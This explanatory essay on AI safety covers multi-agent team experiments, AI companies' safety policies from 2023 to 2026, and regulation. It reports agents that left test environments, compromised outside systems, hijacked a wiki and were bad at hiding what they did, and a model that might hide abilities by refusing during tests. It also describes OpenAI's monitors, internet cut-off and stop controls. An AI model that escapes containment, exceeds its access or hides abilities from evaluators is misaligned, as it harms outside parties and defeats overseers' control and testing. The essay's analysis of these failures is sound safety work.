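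Nobody had weakened the models. Testing each model alone would not have revealed the problem, and a small gap on one task did not predict a small gap on another. These results are some of the clearest evidence from AI that a weakness can stay hidden until someone tests the whole system.

#### How the researchers identified the cause

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. To look for it among the agents, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the records of each run. The model checked whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. It also checked whether agents passed the problem to someone else or explained it away. It had to support each finding with an exact quotation.

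In the sepsis task, teams tested their programs, noticed problems and fixed them less often than single agents did. Averaged over the five models, a single agent's program caught 24.1 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. Among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the difference was 3.9 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

That is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The explanation is also much weaker for the news recommender, where the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, so something else must have made those teams less cautious.

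#### What helped

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes to the teams. In one, they named a programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change anyone's code. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work.

| Change | Gain in the sepsis task, percentage points | Gain in the news task, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
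| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Safety lead only | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Specification only | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The results behind these averages varied by model, with the safety lead or the specification alone helping some teams a great deal and others hardly at all. Only the combination helped reliably, and one model's news team still remained 8 points behind the single agent. The lead made testing and repair more likely, while the specification apparently made each programmer more cautious without increasing testing.

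Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The reviewers ran on the same model as the programmers, so they might have shared blind spots, like Yang's judges, but that can't be the main explanation because a single agent running on that model did better without any reviewer.

Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap in the sepsis task either. According to one review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the bank's supervisors had a similar problem with shared responsibility.

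Some strengthening therefore takes little work to set up. In this case it took new instructions for the manager and one programmer, with no retraining. The drawback was that catching more sepsis cases meant treating more patients. Someone could also delete the instructions as easily as add them, so strengthening and weakening are about equally easy here.

#### Agents that serve different people

Srinivasan's agents shared one task, but agents often work for people who want different things. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams where each person had their own agent. Their 77 scenarios covered four situations: sharing a computing budget, merging code before a deadline, booking urgent patients into a full clinic, and arranging group meals or trips.

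Teams did worse in all four. With Claude Opus 5, agents sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams also had more idle members. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents.

The effective remedy depended on the problem. A lead agent improved results for the shared budget but made almost no difference to group orders, where agents often placed the order before another agent's message had reached them. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders, 46% succeeded without any change, and 47% succeeded with a lead in charge of placing the order. The rate rose to 73% when the system required the agent to read all its messages before ordering.

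In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that could exchange messages did worse than teams that could not, though both could leave notes in patients' records. In the scenarios where information about a patient arrived over several calls, some agent eventually had every relevant fact for 80% of the patients Opus 5 teams failed to book in time. The agents mostly lacked a clear rule about what to do. Stricter instructions to book urgent patients raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

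*Worse Together* is weaker evidence about safeguards than *Aligning AI Teams*, because most of its scenarios measure whether people get what they need rather than whether the system prevents harm. It is better evidence that the problem is not limited to Claude, because it also includes tests of models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family.

### From simulations to real use

The simulations are useful for showing cause and effect. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team arrangements at random, so differences in average safety between arrangements are very likely due to the arrangements themselves. A company would find it impractical to run the same hospital project 30 times with and without a safety lead.

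The sizes of the effects probably won't carry over to real projects. No program could meet both goals of the sepsis task, so every team had to sacrifice something. Real projects often have more room for compromise, and a hospital would normally have people test such a program before using it. On the other hand, real teams may work for longer on larger projects, where it can more easily become unclear who is responsible for what.

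Simulated people are another source of error. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment that compared simulated customers with real ones in retail tasks. An AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. A difference of a few points between two arrangements could therefore disappear in real use, but the 59-point gap in the sepsis task is much too large to attribute to this kind of error.

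Evidence from real use is still scarce. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts many more interactions between agents soon but reports great uncertainty about how they will look at scale. Paliskara and colleagues mention an incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki, but it doesn't test their account of competing users because those agents shared a goal.

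Karunanithi's study needs the least extrapolation, because part of it used real tools and the arithmetic applies to any catalogue. A company can count its confidential tools and check every permission before an agent uses the tools. Finding out how often agents in a real team ignore a problem is harder, because someone has to read the records of projects that seemed to go well.

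## AI companies' safety policies, 2023 to 2026

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. A safety policy is a company's published rules for making those decisions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Later that year, it explained the need for such policies by comparing AI to a car industry in which any new car might unexpectedly gain a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

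### How a weak test disables the rest

These policies work as a chain. The company tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the result passes a threshold, the company must add stronger protections before training the model further or releasing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives an example from September 2026. OpenAI concluded that its model Astra, given the right tools, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first use of that rating, which required it to strengthen the safeguards.

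If the test misses the danger, the stronger protections are never used. Suppose the stronger protections would stop 95% of attempts at misuse, the ordinary protections would stop none, and the test detects 60% of dangerous models. On average, the policy stops 57% of attempts. Improving the stronger protections from 95% to 99% raises that to only 59%, whereas improving the test's detection rate from 60% to 90% raises it to about 86%.

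Sometimes a company has no test for the behaviour that matters. OpenAI, for example, had none for flattery before its GPT-4o update. A test can also mislead. Anthropic (2023) warned that a model trained to refuse harmful requests might also refuse during a test and so seem to lack an ability it had. A thief who stole the model could almost certainly remove the refusals by fine-tuning, for less than 1% of the original training cost.

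Anthropic also allowed for improvement between tests. It aimed to set its warning threshold so that a model at the threshold would need six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous. Effective computing power counts better training methods as well as more hardware. Anthropic would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly missed the threshold on one test could have almost four times the threshold's computing power by the next, but would still need about 1.5 times more to reach the danger level. That margin shrinks or disappears if the test underestimates the model's abilities.

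### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its protections fell behind its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable feature and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. Anthropic dropped the commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

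| | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to delay a model | Whenever it lacks the protections the model requires | Only for extremely capable models, if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have strong protections that it can't yet match |
| How it judges danger | Specified tests at set intervals | A written argument about the risk |
| Stronger protections for future models | Required | Mostly recommended for the whole industry |
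| What it publishes | Test results, where possible | Regular risk reports and a list of safety goals |

Ambiguous tests were one reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, because its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Unclear test results, like wrong ones, can therefore stop a policy from working.

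Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that some protections might be impossible for one company alone. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

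Each company's restraint would then depend on what it expects the others to do, as each depositor's did at Silicon Valley Bank. A rule binding every developer could help as a deposit guarantee does, by removing the fear of being the only one to wait. But the rule would be harder to maintain than a guarantee, because some developers might race ahead even if all the others paused.

Anthropic replaced the promise with risk reports every three to six months, in which it explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The reports also cover models it uses only internally, if those pose significant extra risks. The chief executive and one other officer give final approval, whereas the Navy's submarine programme lets any of three separate offices halt a certification. Anthropic's board and an independent trust must also approve a report if the argument for going ahead relies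 heavily on the risks competitors already pose. Outside review is compulsory only when Anthropic heavily redacts a report on a model that could, for example, compress two years of AI progress into one. In February 2026 none of its models required such a review.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company might not keep. They report an argument that a strict rule can weaken the test it depends on. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold under the old policy, because doing so could trigger expensive protections or even a pause. But they also think that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. By July, AI companies were retreating from their pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies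 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), though Anthropic's example may not be the reason.

Anthropic had been loosening its promise for some time, giving more weight in each version to what competitors were doing. In 2023, it said it might relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, allowed it to do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Under the third, Anthropic starts from weaker commitments and strengthens them mainly if competitors do the same or it is well ahead.

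Anthropic can add a sentence to a policy as quickly as it can remove one, but the protections themselves took longer. Anthropic activated its stronger set in May 2025, 20 months after first promising it, and the rewrite kept that set in place. The rewrite mostly weakened a promise about the future. But a promise is useful only if people believe it, and if Anthropic restored the 2023 wording, outsiders would reasonably trust it less than they did the first time. This is a real asymmetry between weakening and strengthening, although its size is uncertain because Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever have paused.

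### The critics' case

The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, argues in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that weaker commitments speed up AI development, and that faster development gives companies more reason to weaken their commitments again. The three versions of Anthropic's safety policy fit this pattern, but nobody has measured whether the loosening made development faster.

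On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center and a group of scientists, lawyers and technology leaders published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, but also Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. Some signatories run AI companies.

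The statement also says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". That is a poor description of the February rewrite, which the company announced and explained on its website. It fits the October 2024 change better, since that exception appeared in a footnote. The charge of racing is harder to answer. Anthropic argues that the world is safer with careful developers at the front, but this defence works only if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, and outsiders have few ways to check.

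Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, makes a different criticism. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that Anthropic's policies always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do. If she is right, even the 2023 policy had the wrong priorities.

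### Restriction and proof after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents left companies' test environments and compromised outside systems. OpenAI responded within weeks, and Anthropic later slowed its work.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Restriction |
| 28 September | OpenAI holds back the model GPT-6.1 Astra | Restriction |
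| 28 September | OpenAI publishes early guidelines for safety cases | Step towards proof |
| 9 November | OpenAI announces Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs | New safeguard |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces that outside assessors will work inside the company | Step towards proof |
| 18 November | OpenAI sets out safeguards for research, internal use and release | New safeguards |
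| 30 November | Anthropic says it has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks | Restriction |

During the pause, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had not balanced that persistence well enough against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

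A company can stop training without evidence that the system is safe, but it should need such evidence to restart. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. OpenAI was still working on its framework three days before training resumed.

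A pause of less than two weeks is far too short to prove that a model won't escape. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 training runs without an escape to be 95% confident that a model escapes in fewer than 1 run in 100. It can't do that many runs of its largest models, so it has to rely on evidence from deliberate attacks on the containment and from smaller models, which may behave differently.

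Khlaaf and Myers West had already complained in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI developers use terms such as "safety case" more loosely than safety engineers do. Engineers assess a nuclear plant against a level of risk that elected representatives and regulators have accepted, whereas AI companies choose the acceptable level themselves. OpenAI's candour about the limits of its documents partly answers the complaint about terminology, but the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

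The new safeguards look more substantial. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

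By comparison, CrowdStrike needed 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty file. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and by then an agent may already have done something irreversible. Removing the internet connection is probably more dependable because it works even if no one notices a problem.

In the autumn, OpenAI therefore imposed restrictions and strengthened some safeguards quickly, then proved more slowly that the measures worked. A company can disconnect a training system and build a stop button within weeks. Showing that both will hold against a more capable model takes longer, and the company may have to do it again for each new model.

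#### A delay of six weeks

Anthropic's delay of its next large training run was purely a restriction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the start to January to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

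That is about 6% of the six weeks, which seems plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors don't have to wait. The figure supports the company's argument that one developer achieves little by pausing alone. It doesn't measure how much better Anthropic's security will be in January. Better security was the stated purpose of the delay and could justify it by itself.

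The delay also complicates the criticism of the February rewrite. Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to do so, which shows that a company can pause without a prior commitment. But Anthropic chose how long to wait and what to do in the meantime, whereas the 2023 policy would have required it to wait until specified protections were ready.

### Self-assessment and the Boeing 737 MAX

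Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a sensor, and the pilots could not override it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to competition with Airbus, because modifying the old 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Boeing gradually gave the software more authority while letting it rely on a single sensor, and approved each change as acceptable.

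Boeing employees, acting as authorised representatives of the FAA, also did much of the safety analysis and certification that the agency was supposed to oversee. When the FAA's own engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash and took 20 months to let it fly again, so here too, proving the aircraft safe took much longer than restricting it.

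Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions in AI companies, which write the safety tests, run them and decide what to do about the results. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, each release without a disaster makes the next seem safer, and researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide. Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages. A model should advance only if there is positive evidence that it is safe, and the people who can stop it shouldn't answer to the people who want to release it. OpenAI's new reviews meet the first requirement if a model stays at its current stage until the evidence is good enough, but it isn't clear that they meet the second.

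The parallel with Boeing is strong on incentives, since in both cases the company that gains from a favourable result helps to produce it. It is weaker on history, because Boeing had to satisfy a public agency, using standards developed over decades, before that agency's independence eroded. AI companies have never faced comparable oversight, so the comparison understates how little oversight they have had. Barkett and colleagues also admit that AI companies discuss their own dangers much more openly than Boeing or NASA did, and that "consistency is not proof". All three of their historical cases ended in disaster, which is a common weakness in research on drift.

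One suggested way to tell drift from learning is to look at what prompts each change in a company's policy. The company is probably learning if the changes follow new safety information, and probably drifting if they follow competitors' moves and make the rules more permissive.

By this test, Anthropic's growing allowance for competitors looks like drift, while its decision to stop relying on fixed tests that had become ambiguous looks more like learning. OpenAI's changes in the autumn of 2026 also look like learning, because they followed incidents. But the test can't always separate the two, since a company may sincerely learn that its competitors will not follow its example. A fuller study would have plenty of material, since Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026, as many as in the previous 29 months.

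#### Can ordinary security contain the risks?

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic. They describe AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers society can manage one by one with familiar methods. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they argue that the incidents were mainly security failures and that known methods would have prevented the most prominent one. They would spend extra money on AI control (ways to limit and monitor what a model can do even if it misbehaves) before spending more on training models to behave well. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

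They point out that the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. Society therefore got a warning and reacted strongly. This is a fair point, though warnings don't always lead to action, as the years of close encounters over the Potomac showed.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not think control is a solved problem, and they concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. That concession supports Barkett and colleagues' theory of why competent organisations fail to use safeguards they already know about. The two accounts are compatible, since ordinary security probably could have prevented the worst of the 2026 incidents, and commercial pressure may explain why it wasn't in place.

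Both pairs of conclusions give outsiders a reason to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a sound audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

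OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and describes arrangements for working on site, interviewing employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and settling disputes. This improves on self-assessment, but OpenAI set up the pilot, and assessors who depend on a company's cooperation have less power than a regulator that can demand entry.

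### Rules that governments make and revoke

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the US government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The government kept the AI safety institute it had set up alongside the order but later renamed it.

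Congress has not replaced the order with a law. As of 4 December 2026, members had put forward three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

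Biden's order also took effect with a signature, so a like-for-like comparison shows little asymmetry, as with the NRC's rules. The order better illustrates a weakness of the quickest rules to make, which is that they are also the easiest to revoke. A president can order safeguards immediately, but the next president can cancel them just as quickly.

Company policies have had some more lasting effects. According to Williams and Freund, they served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's and New York's laws require developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so a company covered by them can no longer simply abandon its policy, though it can still weaken what the policy promises. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to adopt stronger rules that require AI developers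 to secure the systems they control.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, more than five years later. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had left test environments.

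The investigations may depend on an exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that it covers a company's internal testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could withdraw a dangerous product from sale but would have little power over the tests in which the 2026 incidents began.
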